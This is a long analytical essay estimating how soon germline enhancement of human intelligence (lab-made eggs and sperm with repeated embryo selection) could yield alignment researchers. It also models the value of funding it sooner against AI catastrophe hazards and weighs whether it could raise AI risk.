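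Researchers trying to grow human eggs and sperm from stem cells made progress in 2026. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) reports that the Californian start-up turned blood cells into stem cells, and then into miniature ovaries containing early egg cells. In July a University of Pennsylvania team published a similar advance for sperm, which Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) describes as the most advanced stage so far. The team mixed human cells with supporting cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted them into live mice, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. After six months the human cells had become spermatogonia, the cells from which sperm develop, but most stopped there and none matured. Eoin Whelan, one of the researchers, said that clinical use was still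 a long way off (Wen, 2026, *实验室培养精子*).

Forecasts for the remaining steps vary by several years. The Guardian reported that estimates at a January 2025 meeting of the UK fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), ranged from two or three years, which the meeting considered optimistic, to a decade. Later that year, the developmental geneticist Katsuhiko Hayashi said his team was about seven years from viable human sperm (PET's *Towards the creation of sperm and eggs in the lab*). The most optimistic estimate has nearly passed, and there are still no mature cells. Hayashi's estimate implies 2032, and the ten-year estimate implies 2035.

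Hayashi's own record is a reason to be cautious about his forecast. He produced usable mouse eggs from skin cells in 2016, and they gave rise to healthy pups. Ten years later, the human version of the technique is still immature. His forecast also covers only the sperm, which a lab would still have to combine with a method for repeated selection.

Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful in *Methods for strong human germline engineering*. He argues that success would probably take much less than a Manhattan Project, and that researchers could start with a few edits or one transplanted chromosome and add more later. Starting small is safer, but the first children born with these methods might not be strongly enhanced. The wait for strongly enhanced children to grow up and become researchers would then begin some years after the first birth.

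A reasonable middle estimate for finishing all the laboratory work is nine years from now, with six if it goes quickly and twenty if it goes slowly. The six- and nine-year estimates assume that repeated selection will be ready at about the same time as the eggs and sperm. That assumption is optimistic, because infertile couples need only one healthy egg or sperm cell, so the companies serving them have little reason to develop repeated selection.

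### Safety tests and legal permission

A method that works in the laboratory still needs evidence that the children will be healthy. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2025) says the UK would need rigorous safety testing, extensive public engagement and a change in the law before anyone there could use lab-made eggs or sperm to have a child.

Some harms take a long time to appear. Bartolomei (2026) reports in *Mouse offspring conceived by in vitro fertilization exhibit accelerated reproductive aging* that the ovaries of mice conceived by ordinary IVF failed early. The finding may not apply to people, but it came 48 years after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. A short trial of a much larger intervention could not rule out similar problems.

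Tests in monkeys would be more informative than tests in mice, and the leader of the Pennsylvania team wants to use macaques to check whether the early sperm cells work. Macaques take about four years to reach breeding age, so following two generations to adulthood would take around nine years, including pregnancies. If the monkey studies began only once the human method was ready, they would add nine years to the lead time. A funder could remove most of that delay by paying for the studies earlier, using macaque versions of the same cells.

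The law is also slow to change. British law prohibits using lab-made eggs and sperm in treatment, as the HFEA confirmed when it welcomed a 2026 report calling for reform. Parliament has updated the governing Act only once in 35 years, according to PoliticsHome. To save time, HFEA members have suggested that Parliament create a power to permit lab-made eggs and sperm later through secondary legislation, so that it would not have to reopen the whole Act when the science was ready (PET's *HFEA recommends law review in light of lab made eggs and sperm*). This would help only with selection, because the ban on editing embryos for reproduction is a separate obstacle.

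Legalising a procedure doesn't quickly bring large numbers of patients either. In 2015 the UK legalised mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases. By August 2024 the regulator had approved 32 patients (HFEA, 2024). A hedge that needs a thousand enhanced people could not rely on a programme that grew this slowly.

Parents can travel, so the first enhanced children will probably be born wherever the rules are loosest. Some companies are already trying to sell lab-made sperm, which is too early according to *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026). If one country with good clinics allowed the treatment, legal barriers elsewhere would limit the number of enhanced children more than they delayed the first births. Testing and approval might then add two years to the laboratory work, though five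 seems more likely. Ten is possible if regulators insist on following several generations of monkeys or a small first group of children.

### Growing up

Fertility treatment and pregnancy take about a year. After that, Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years before the child does useful research, and points out that John von Neumann began making important contributions to mathematics at about 20. Beren allows at least 20 years. Most scientists start later, since they finish their doctorates in their mid or late twenties, so 25 years is a reasonable slow estimate.

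It would be extraordinary for someone to start alignment research at 15. Strongly enhanced children might learn university mathematics at 12, and good tutoring from people or AI could help. But brains take many years to mature, and nobody knows a safe way to speed this up. Alignment research also seems to require more than quick learning. Yudkowsky and Soares want people who can notice when they are fooling themselves, and a teenager has had little experience of being wrong about research.

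Money can buy better teaching, which might remove two or three years at the end. It cannot do much about the first fifteen.

### Adult methods

A treatment for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen agrees that he would work on one if he thought it would arrive sooner, but he doubts it would. Geneticists can learn which variants go with high ability from the billions of people already alive. Nobody has comparable data on what makes an adult brain smarter, so researchers would have to find out by experiment. Each attempt might take a year or more before anyone could measure the result, and the next version might take years to develop. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not whether it makes a human better at philosophy or mathematics. Most of these experiments have to happen one after another, so he expects the work to take decades.

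He also thinks adult brains are harder to improve because they have already pruned many of their long-range connections. In his overview, he puts the ceiling for adult gene editing at two or three standard deviations, optimistically. Today's brain implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major effect would probably need more than a million. Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they enter the brain.

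The best reply to his "decades" is that a method for adults could take twenty years longer to develop than reprogenetics and still produce its first researcher at the same time. If adult enhancement needed 25 years of experiments, it would arrive before most of the children in the timelines below had grown up.

His ceiling is also less of a drawback than it looks. Two or three standard deviations is 30 to 45 IQ points, not far below the 50 that he calculates for repeated selection with today's scores. And a funder could offer the treatment to excellent alignment researchers, who could consent for themselves and have already chosen and trained for the work.

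The adult route may never work at all. Reprogenetics has a known sequence of problems to solve, and every part of it has had partial success in animals or cells. Nothing comparable exists for adults, and Benson-Tilsen is right that this makes a large bet harder to justify. But someone who thinks the world has only 20 years should prefer a small chance of success in 15 years to a good chance in 35. Adult methods therefore look like the only biological bet on a short timeline, though reprogenetics looks better on a long one.

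### How much AI could speed this up

AI already helps with the laboratory work. The company Conception checks whether its cells are developing correctly by comparing them with a large dataset on human ovaries, partly using its own deep learning models. AI could also improve genetic prediction, suggest which signals will make a cell mature, and analyze the results of thousands of experiments at once.

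Biology will still benefit from AI more slowly than mathematics did. An AI can test a mathematical idea with a proof checker almost immediately, but the Pennsylvania researchers had to leave their cells in mice for six months to see what would happen. Beren similarly points out that an AI company can release a new model within days, while a medical breakthrough can take decades to reach patients.

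Suppose the laboratory and testing stages would take 14 years without further help from AI, with five of those years spent designing experiments and understanding the results, and the other nine spent waiting for cells, animals and regulators. If AI made the design and analysis ten times faster, the 14 years would fall to nine and a half. AI could save more time by choosing better experiments, so that researchers needed fewer. But even if it removed all 14 years, pregnancy and growing up would still take 21 years.

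AI could speed up adult methods much more than reprogenetics. If it made all research three times faster, an adult method that would have taken 30 years would take ten, while reprogenetics would go from 35 years to about 26. But AI capable of this would probably also bring the dangerous period closer.

### Fast, middle and slow totals

The table below adds up the stages, counting from a first grant at the end of 2026. Genetic prediction has no row because it can continue alongside the laboratory work.

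| Years needed | Fast | Middle | Slow | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory methods for large gains | 6 | 9 | 20 | Yes, with more teams working in parallel |
| Further safety tests and legal permission | 2 | 5 | 10 | Partly, by starting both early |
| Fertility treatment and pregnancy | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Growing up and training | 15 | 20 | 25 | Very little |
| **Total** | **24** | **35** | **56** | |
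| **First useful research** | **2050** | **2061** | **2082** | |
| **Years a large programme could remove** | **1–2** | **about 5** | **about 10** | |

The fast case assumes that Hayashi's date of 2032 is correct, that some country permits the treatment soon afterwards, and that the children are useful researchers at 15. The middle case uses the slower estimate from the HFEA meeting.

Beren expects enhancement to take at least 40 to 50 years in total, including 15 to 30 before anyone can deploy the technology widely. His plan, which involves artificial wombs and millions of children a year, is far larger than a hedge requires. A few thousand children could come from ordinary clinics and pregnancies, so the first might be born sooner than he expects. The slow case still uses his upper figure of 30 years for the laboratory, testing and legal stages combined, because each could run into an unforeseen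 obstacle.

The last row is a judgement that no published study directly supports. It assumes that a large, well-run programme could save about a third of the laboratory, testing and legal time in the middle and slow cases. It would save less in the fast case because nearly everything there already goes well. A single grant of a few million dollars would save much less, perhaps some months, depending on where it went. The company Conception has wealthy backers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, and a large potential market among people who want children, so extra money for making eggs might only replace money that would have come anyway. Repeated selection, correcting epigenetic marks in selected cells, and long monkey studies have fewer commercial sponsors.

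A programme that cut five years from the middle case would bring the first useful research forward from 2061 to 2056. The estimates in the previous section therefore depend on either serious funding or some luck with the biology.

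## Calculating the value of starting sooner

Suppose a large programme gives the world its first enhanced researchers five years sooner. The benefit is the chance that a catastrophe would fall between the date they would finish their work on this schedule and the date they would finish on the slower one. If the catastrophe would come before both dates or after both, the five years make no difference.

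*The benefit of intervening sooner* (Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2022) turns this idea into a model. The model is short enough to work through completely, and a funder can enter different beliefs about AI and see how the results change.

### The chance of catastrophe between two dates

Let *s*₁ be the year in which the enhancement method is ready if someone speeds it up, and *s*₂ the year in which it would be ready otherwise. After that the plan needs another *t* years to solve alignment, so it finishes in year *s*₁ + *t* or *s*₂ + *t*. Nobody knows *t* in advance, and the model averages over its possible values:

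gain = ∫ f(*t*) × [F(*t* + *s*₂) − F(*t* + *s*₁)] d*t*

F(*x*) is the probability that catastrophe has come by year *x*, so the difference in square brackets is the chance that it comes after the faster plan would have finished and before the slower one would. The integral adds up this chance for every *t* from zero upwards, each weighted by f(*t*), the likelihood of that *t*.

In the post's simplest example, catastrophe has a 1% chance of coming in each of the next 100 years. Finishing five years sooner then reduces the risk by five percentage points times the chance that the plan finishes within the century. More generally, the gain is roughly the number of years saved times the annual probability of catastrophe around the time the plan would finish. Benson-Tilsen's rule of thumb is that saving *n* years reduces the risk by *n*/2 or *n*/3 percentage points, which is about 1.7 to 2.5 points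 for five years.

In his main example, the enhanced people spend the first 20 years after the method exists growing up, with no chance of solving alignment. They then have to complete ten stages of research, one after another, which take two years each on average. A stage's chance of ending in the next month is the same however long it has already lasted. The ten stages together take 20 years on average, and usually between 14 and 26. The hazard rate is 5% a year, so there is an even chance that catastrophe comes within 14 years.

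These assumptions fit the timeline in the previous section quite well. In the middle case the first enhanced children are born around 2041 (year 15, counting from 2026), or 2036 (year 10) if a large programme saves five years. Research begins in 2061 or 2056, and the enhanced researchers solve alignment, on average, in 2081 or 2076. The estimates of the chance that the hedge arrives in time covered only the period until the researchers were ready to start, so in this model the world has to survive about 20 years longer.

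### A formula for a constant hazard

The post computes its results numerically, but with a constant annual hazard *h* there is an exact formula. The chance of reaching year *x* without a catastrophe is (1 − *h*)^*x*. The chance that catastrophe comes between the two finishing dates is then

(1 − *h*)^(*s*₁ + *t*) − (1 − *h*)^(*s*₂ + *t*) = (1 − *h*)^*t* × [(1 − *h*)^*s*₁ − (1 − *h*)^*s*₂]

The part in square brackets does not depend on *t*, which leaves only the average of (1 − *h*)^*t*. This is the chance that the world survives both the research period and the growing-up period.

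Growing up takes exactly 20 years, which gives (1 − *h*)^20. Each research stage is a race between two random events. The stage ends at a rate of one half per year, because it lasts two years on average. Catastrophe comes at a rate of *r* = −ln(1 − *h*) per year, which is the annual hazard converted into a continuous rate. The stage ends first with probability ½ / (½ + *r*), or 1 / (1 + 2*r*), and this has to happen ten times in a row. So

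gain = (1 − *h*)^20 × (1 + 2*r*)^(−10) × [(1 − *h*)^*s*₁ − (1 − *h*)^*s*₂]

With a 5% hazard, *r* is 0.0513. The world has a 35.8% chance of getting through the 20 years of growing up and a 37.7% chance of then getting through the research. For year 10 instead of year 15, the bracketed term is 13.5%, and the product of the three is 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, the same as in Benson-Tilsen's post. For year 5 instead of year 10, the formula gives 0.0236 and the post has 0.023, apparently because he dropped the last digit. His other two figures for this hazard, 0.042 for year 5 instead of 15 and 0.032 for year 10 instead of 20, also match the formula.

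The table shows what having the method in year 10 instead of year 15 is worth at different hazards:

| Annual hazard | Chance of getting through 20 years of growing up | Chance of getting through the research | Chance of catastrophe between years 10 and 15 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 82% | 4.4% | 3.0 |
| 3% | 54% | 55% | 10.4% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 36% | 38% | 13.5% | 1.8 |
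| 10% | 12% | 15% | 14.3% | 0.26 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 0.002 |

The gain is largest, at about 3.5 percentage points, when the hazard is near 2%. It is smaller at lower hazards because there is less risk to prevent. It also falls sharply at higher hazards, because catastrophe becomes more likely to come before the plan can finish on either schedule. At the bottom of the table, the hazard is 20%, four times that in the original example, and the gain is nearly 900 times smaller.

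Benson-Tilsen's 2026 *FAQ* returns to the argument with simpler numbers. It compares a plan that saves the world in year 40 with one that does so in year 50, leaving out uncertainty about how long the research takes. The gain is (1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50, which is about 5 percentage points at a 5% hazard and 1 percentage point at a 10% hazard, which he calls extremely aggressive. Both figures are higher than those in the table, mainly because they assume ten years of acceleration instead of five, and because the plan finishes ten years before the expected finish in the 2022 model.

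The forum curator who promoted the *FAQ* has shorter timelines than its author, but thought this part of the argument should persuade even people who are fairly confident that AGI is near. That depends on how confident they are. A 10% annual hazard implies an even chance of catastrophe within seven years, and five years of acceleration would still be worth a quarter of a percentage point. A 20% hazard implies an even chance within about three years, and acceleration is then worth almost nothing. In the *FAQ*'s example of year 40 instead of year 50, the gain would be about 0.01 percentage points.

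### When the hazard itself is uncertain

Few people are sure of a single hazard rate. Consider a funder who thinks there is an 80% chance that the world is fast, with a hazard of 20% a year, and a 20% chance that it is slow, with a hazard of 3%. The gain from having the method in year 10 instead of year 15 is

0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 3.1 ≈ 0.63 percentage points

More than 99% of this value comes from the slow world. The funder thinks the slow world is unlikely, but it is almost the only one in which enhanced researchers could finish.

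The funder expects one of two quite different worlds, so the gain should be calculated for each hazard separately and then averaged according to the probability of each world. Averaging the hazards first gives 16.6% a year, and putting that into the formula gives a gain of only 0.012 percentage points, about a fiftieth of the right answer. A steady 16.6% hazard leaves almost no chance of a long future, whereas the funder gives a one in five chance to a world that has a decent chance of lasting for decades.

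Economists have identified the same mistake in discounting. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) considered an investment that pays off centuries from now, at an unknown interest rate. He showed that one should average the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today under each possible rate) rather than the rates themselves. High rates shrink a distant payoff to almost nothing, so the lowest possible rate ends up determining its value. The chance of surviving to year *t* works exactly like a discount factor, with the hazard in place of the interest rate.

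The funder's beliefs will also change over time. The chance that the world is slow rises from 20% to 63% after ten years without a catastrophe, and to 92% after 20, because a fast world would probably have ended by then. The hazard the funder should expect for the coming year therefore falls from 16.6% at the start to 9.3% after ten years and 4.3% after 20, even though the hazard within each world stays constant.

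Replacing the two worlds with a continuous range of possible catastrophe rates is more realistic and gives a similar result. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a similar problem for an animal that stores food which others may steal. If the animal does not know the rate of theft, it should weight each possible rate by its probability. When the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with average *k*, the chance that the food is still there after *t* years is 1 / (1 + *kt*), which falls much more slowly than it would at a known rate of *k*. With an average catastrophe rate of 0.166 a year, the chance of a catastrophe between years 50 and 55, roughly when the two plans would finish, is 0.88%.

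This also answers an objection to *New cause area*, a later post in which Benson-Tilsen repeats the argument. A reader found the argument partly convincing, but thought it assumed that AGI was far enough away for enhancement to matter, and that it was much weaker on shorter timelines. Benson-Tilsen replied by distinguishing when AGI actually arrives from the probabilities a person gives to different dates. If AGI does arrive in ten years, the money will have bought nothing. But a funder who thinks that likely may still give some probability to much later dates, and the gain depends on how much. If the funder gives the slow world a probability of 5% instead of 20%, the gain falls to 0.16 percentage points, and at 1% it falls to about 0.03.

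So it matters a great deal whether real forecasters keep some probability on late dates, as Toby Ord does. He told Wiblin that his median for transformative AI was 2038, although he could not rule it out within nine months. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* he argues that there is too little evidence to pin down the date, and *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. If he splits the remaining 20% equally between the two ends, he gives a 10% chance of a wait of more than a century. A constant hazard with the same median would give about 0.3%. A smooth curve through Ord's figures puts about 1.5% of the probability between years 50 and 55, more than twice the gain for the funder with two worlds. However, his dates are for the arrival of transformative AI, which he does not think has to mean catastrophe.

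In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce*, Benson-Tilsen urges people to act on this kind of spread by working on what would save humanity if AGI took 20 or 50 years, as well as on what would help within ten.

### From 0.63 percentage points to 6 basis points

The 0.63 percentage points assume that catastrophe is certain in the end unless enhanced people prevent it, and that they will. *New cause area* calls some of the model's background assumptions "rather questionable", and the original post says that its results should be scaled down for these reasons. Illustrative discounts, close to the middle estimates given earlier for the chance that the hedge pays off, are:

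- 0.5 for the chance that AI-assisted alignment fails;
- 0.5 for the chance that strong enhancement works;
- 0.4 for the chance that enhanced people then make the difference, after subtracting any harm they do.

The last number, 0.4, is higher than the 25% in the earlier middle estimate because the 25% also included the chance that a catastrophe was coming, which the hazard rate covers here. Without that chance, the estimate is Kennedy's guess of a half, lowered slightly to allow for enhanced people who make things worse.

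After these discounts, bringing strong enhancement forward by five years is worth 0.63 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.063 percentage points, or about 6 basis points.

Since the first discount already covers the chance that AI-assisted alignment fails, the two hazards and the 80/20 split should be conditional on that failure. The split matches the earlier example of 100 futures, in which 40 of the 50 failures came with fast progress. But the hazards here are higher, leaving the world an 8% chance of reaching 2056, compared with 24% in that example. Hazards of 7.4% and 0.74% a year would reproduce the earlier survival chances and give a gain of 1.1 percentage points before the discounts and 11 basis points after them. Slightly more than half of that gain comes from the fast world.

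The model also assumes, rather generously, that the enhanced researchers have a 93% chance of solving alignment within 50 years of the method being ready, as long as no catastrophe comes first. Benson-Tilsen admits this is arguably optimistic but doesn't think it is crazy. The speed of the research matters less than the hazard. If each stage took one year instead of two, the 6 basis points would become about 8.

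### Other solutions, and safer slow worlds

If the hazard stays constant forever, catastrophe is certain unless the plan prevents it. The discount for AI-assisted alignment accounts for one other way to avoid catastrophe, but not for later solutions, such as ordinary researchers finding the right idea in 2065. Suppose that in the slow world there is a 2% chance each year that someone else makes AI safe. Finishing five years sooner then helps only if neither a catastrophe nor another solution comes before the faster plan finishes, and a catastrophe would then come before another solution. Because the 2% annual chance accumulates over half a century, the gain in the slow world drops from 3.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the final figure drops from 6 basis points to about 2.

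The model also assumes that the date of catastrophe is independent of how the plan goes. There are good reasons to think that worlds where advanced AI comes later are safer in other ways too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that AI takeover is less likely in them, because more people and money would have gone into safety and researchers would know more. Progress would probably also be slower once AI could do AI research, leaving more time to use weaker, trusted models to keep stronger ones under control. The main counterargument is that today's models learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to give them human values, and a later kind of AI might lack that advantage.

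Suppose the funder's 80% and 20% are the probabilities of fast and slow worlds before considering whether alignment fails. If alignment fails in 60% of fast worlds but only 10% of slow ones, the overall chance of failure is still 50%, but only one failure in 25 happens in a slow world. The gain after all the discounts is then about 1.3 basis points instead of 6. If alignment instead fails because AI is weak, in 90% of slow worlds and 40% of fast ones, the gain is about 11 basis points. The reason for failure can therefore change the gain by a factor of more than eight. The lower figure deserves more weight because a failure of trust seems more likely.

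Forethought also estimates that preventing a takeover is worth less if AI comes late. It roughly calculates that a future without takeover would be 55% to 90% more valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if it is by 2045, largely because authoritarian governments may have more influence by the later date. This estimate depends on uncertain guesses about politics, and would not matter to a funder who only wants to prevent extinction. Forethought agrees with Benson-Tilsen that slow strategies are worth most if AI comes late, and that some must start early.

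AI could violate the independence assumption in the other direction by speeding up the biology. But it would do so mostly in fast worlds, where this hardly helps because the children would still have to grow up. At a 20% hazard, having the method today instead of in five years would be worth only 2 basis points. In a slow world, AI would help the laboratory work less. If that delayed both dates by five years, to years 15 and 20, the value of starting sooner would fall from 6 basis points to about 5.

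### A hazard that changes

If the hazard changes over time, the gain depends on how likely the world is to reach the late 2070s and then meet a catastrophe within a few years. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year until 2041 and then falls to 1%, because people have learned to handle AI reasonably well. Accelerating by five years is then worth 0.7 percentage points before discounts, compared with 0.26 at a constant 10%. Survivors of the dangerous period would still face a small risk every year, which enhanced researchers could end.

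If the hazard fell to zero instead, which is quite plausible, enhanced people would have nothing left to prevent and the gain would be zero. Someone who thinks of AI risk as a single dangerous period should therefore value enhancement much less than the constant-hazard formula implies. The formula needs little change for someone who expects a long stalemate, with treaties that could break down in any year.

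### A year sooner or a year of pause

Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* claims that if humanity has only one long-term way out, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making a pause in AI development last a year longer. This is exactly right within the model, because the chance that the plan finishes in time depends on how many dangerous years come before it does. Finishing a year sooner and making one of those years safe both reduce that number by one.

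By this measure, Anthropic's six-week delay, which forecasters expected to postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, would be worth as much as getting enhancement two or three days earlier. A programme that brought enhancement forward by five years would be worth as much as a complete and effective worldwide halt lasting five years.

But this claim holds only under three conditions. The pause must remove the hazard entirely, since a pause that only halved it would have to last about two years to have the same effect as a one-year pause that removed it. Biological research must continue during the pause. Enhancement must also be the only solution, which is the condition most likely to fail. A pause gives time to everyone working on AI safety, including people whose ideas have nothing to do with genetics, while faster enhancement helps only if enhancement works. With the discounts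 above, strong enhancement has a one in five chance of both working and making the difference. If other approaches have any real chance, a year of pause is worth more than a year of acceleration.

A pause might also do more harm than good if it is badly implemented (Bostrom 2026). Bostrom examines the timing of superintelligence from the point of view of people already alive, who will die without better medicine. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly just before full deployment. Such a short pause would add little time for children to grow up.

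A pause in AI development and faster enhancement also affect each other. If AI development stopped for the next ten years and then resumed with the same hazards, five years of acceleration would be worth 0.87 percentage points instead of 0.63, because more worlds would last long enough to benefit. With a 20-year pause, it would be worth 1.3 points. But if the pause lasted until the enhanced researchers had finished on the slower schedule, the only benefit of acceleration would be that the pause could end sooner.

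### Whether money can buy five years

The 2022 post assumes that such a plan could be sped up by five or ten years, and notes that a reader might not find this plausible. Benson-Tilsen's organisation, the Berkeley Genomics Project, does not promise such a speed-up. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* says it is hard to tell whether the problem is tractable. The project mostly has neither the ability nor any plans to speed up the large fields that reprogenetics depends on, such as genetics and reproductive technology. Regulation holds back much of the work, and the project does little about that directly. It had two people when it published the appeal, neither of them a trained biologist.

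The case for extra funding rests on the technologies between today's embryo selection and strong reprogenetics. Academics have little reason to plan for these technologies, because they are speculative and controversial and because funding rules restrict research on human embryos. Extra money would therefore plausibly speed up some of the work, but we can't infer from this by how many years.

The gain is roughly proportional to the time saved, so a funder can scale the estimate down for smaller speedups. In the example with two worlds, one year of acceleration is worth about 1.2 basis points after the discounts, and one month is worth about 0.1. If a grant of a few million dollars brought the whole technology forward by six months, it would be worth about 0.6 basis points. A grant that sped up one component while another still delayed the technology would be worth nothing until someone solved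 the other problem.

Money could also raise the chance that strong enhancement works at all, which the model does not include. If the method arrives in year 15, raising that chance from 50% to 55% would be worth about 4 basis points. A funder who doubts that anyone can speed up the method by five years might therefore do better to fund work on the problem that seems most likely to stop the technology altogether, such as giving the selected cells the right epigenetic marks.

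## Checking whether enhancement could raise the risk

The estimate of 6 basis points for starting five years sooner assumes that enhanced people would do more good than harm. If they sped up dangerous AI more than they sped up safety, starting earlier would raise the risk, and a larger programme would raise it further. A funder therefore needs to establish whether enhancement raises or lowers the risk before estimating by how much, because overestimating the benefit by a factor of three wastes money, while getting the direction wrong means paying to make a catastrophe more likely.

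### A break-even condition

Some enhanced people would go into AI, and the rest would become surgeons, novelists or anything else. Of those in AI, suppose a share *c* works on capabilities, which means making AI more powerful, and the others work on safety, including policy. Each capabilities worker raises the probability of catastrophe by *k* on average, and each safety worker lowers it by *a*. Enhancement lowers the risk if

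(1 − *c*) × *a* > *c* × *k*, which is the same as *c* < *a* / (*a* + *k*)

If a safety worker removes as much risk as a capabilities worker adds, enhancement lowers risk as long as fewer than half of the enhanced workers choose capabilities. If a safety worker removes three times as much as a capabilities worker adds, the limit rises to 75%, and at ten times as much it is 91%.

As a starting point, suppose, with invented figures, that capabilities research employs ten times as many people as safety research, and that adding 1% more people speeds up either field by the same percentage. One extra safety researcher then speeds up safety by ten times the percentage that one extra capabilities researcher speeds up capabilities. If enhanced people split between the fields in the same ratio as everyone else, about 91% choose capabilities, and both fields speed up by the same percentage.

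Even speeding up both fields equally might not be neutral. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists every way he can think of that enhancement might backfire, points out that if alignment is already losing the race, an equal speed-up makes it lose sooner. Treaties and changes in public opinion would still take as long as they do now, so they would fall behind both fields.

The model in the previous section cannot show a loss, because it assumes that catastrophe is certain unless enhanced people prevent it. If someone else might also solve the problem, enhanced people could do harm by bringing catastrophe about before that happens. In the slow world, the annual hazard is 3% and the annual chance that someone else makes AI safe is 2%, so the chance of an eventual catastrophe without enhanced researchers is 60%. Once they are at work, it is 37% if the hazard stays the same. But some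 of them will push AI forward, and if that raises the hazard above about 6.2% a year, they leave the world worse off. If there is only an even chance that they can solve alignment at all, the limit is about 4.6%. The same limits apply to speeding up enhancement, since that only makes it more likely that the world lasts until these people are working.

So the hazard would have to rise by at least half before the net effect turned negative. Whether a few thousand enhanced people could raise it that much depends on who is doing AI research by the 2050s. If AI is capable but untrustworthy, it can do most of the capabilities research, and one more brilliant human adds much less to that work than to alignment. This is probably the best reason to expect a positive net effect. It is a weaker reason during a long pause, when the AI systems may be switched off and human theorists would matter to capabilities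 research again.

### Whether more ideas favour safety

Benson-Tilsen uses the reversal test to argue that more intelligence probably lowers the risk, but his own list includes a reply to it. Institutions have adapted to people as they are, and so has whatever ability governments have to control dangerous technology. A fast change could disrupt that ability, so the present level of intelligence might be better than a higher one. This reply is stronger if millions of people are enhanced than if a few thousand enhanced people are born over several years.

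Writing as tsvibt, he makes a more substantial argument that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. It takes less understanding to build an AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits people, just as it takes less knowledge to cut a patient open than to perform surgery. Capabilities researchers can also learn from each failed model and try again, but people may not get another chance after failing to align a superintelligence. Extra brainpower should help most with problems that people can't solve by trial and error.

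But even if alignment needs more thought than capabilities research, it might benefit less from enhancement. Benson-Tilsen lists reasons why. A new training method works with many architectures and datasets, so one idea in capabilities quickly leads to others, and many people can work in parallel. Progress in alignment often consists of showing that some approach can't work, and newcomers must learn most of those results before they can contribute. He concludes that people who are only somewhat smarter would help capabilities more, and that alignment gains most from extremely smart ones. The first enhancements will probably be moderate, so the early effect could be harmful even if a later generation would more than make up for it.

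He also distinguishes "red" capabilities research, which runs proven ideas on huge amounts of computing power, from "blue" research, which looks for new ideas and often needs only ordinary computers and conversation. Enhanced people would speed up blue research more, because it depends more on difficult ideas. Regulators can find a large data centre, but it is hard even to define which theoretical discussions they should stop. Speeding up blue research is the most serious item on the list for this funder, because most of the hedge's chance of having enough time came from a long pause, and a pause controls blue research least.

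Benson-Tilsen usually responds to such objections by saying that the problems they describe also take more brainpower to solve. If society keeps steering clever people into dangerous work, then fixing society is a hard problem too. He may be right, but the new capabilities researchers would start work at the same time as the people who might fix the incentives.

### Whether smarter people would see the danger

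Rafe Kennedy worries that people slightly smarter than John von Neumann might miss the danger and join work on AI capabilities. Von Neumann helped design the atomic bomb. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* makes a similar point. After some correction, the reader's estimates imply that roughly six or seven million people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are trying to do anything about AI risk. Ten years ago the explanation could have been that they had never heard of it, but now strategic judgement seems to have surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

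That is good evidence against expecting enhanced people to choose safety unprompted. It is weaker evidence about whether enhancement raises or lowers the risk, because most of those millions don't build AI either. The break-even condition depends on the ratio among those who do, and on whether that ratio improves with ability. Nobody in the discussion offers data on that.

Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement might make people more cautious about AGI. He argues that even the leaders of capabilities research don't want to die, and that people who quickly work out consequences would feel the danger more vividly, just as people who understood exponential growth were frightened early in a pandemic. He admits that very smart people can also talk themselves into false beliefs, especially when money is involved. He also hopes that today's researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings about AGI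 if they came from nearly everyone in a large group of obviously more capable people. That depends on the group agreeing, and a close-knit group could just as easily agree on a mistaken view.

The ratio could also be worse. Capabilities work offers more money and status, and the companies would recruit enhanced people deliberately. The first parents to use a controversial technology may be unusually willing to ignore warnings, and might pass that attitude on to their children. Benson-Tilsen compares raising intelligence without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

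A funder can't avoid this risk by choosing who benefits. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the technology will be open to everyone, because restricting it seems wrong and would probably fail. A funder could still influence how the children grow up. He suggests good parenting, a healthy intellectual environment and, with more hesitation, influencing traits besides intelligence. He also suspects, though he calls the idea speculative, that some gifted children turn to AI because they lack peers and look for ambitious projects they can do alone, so having more peers might help.

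### Whether it would weaken the motive to build AI

People often justify building AGI by saying that humanity needs more intelligence to cure diseases and end scarcity. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of human geniuses could do these things, there would be less reason to gamble on AI. In the discussion of *New cause area*, he calls this a big contribution that critics miss.

Two readers there disagree with Benson-Tilsen. Riccardo Zucco doubts that society would give up AGI if it could get it first. David T says people build AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, more controllable and available much sooner than human geniuses. Benson-Tilsen replies that he is thinking of a particular situation, in which people object to a proposed global ban because AI might cure cancer. He says a safer way to get the same benefits would answer that objection, but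 he is quite uncertain what would make researchers stop working on AGI.

The critics are right that no company will slow down now for the sake of enhanced researchers, because AI systems are already producing major results and the first enhanced researchers are decades off. Benson-Tilsen's argument is stronger once a pause exists. A government that has held back AI for fifteen years will face growing pressure to let development resume, and visible progress on an alternative could help it resist.

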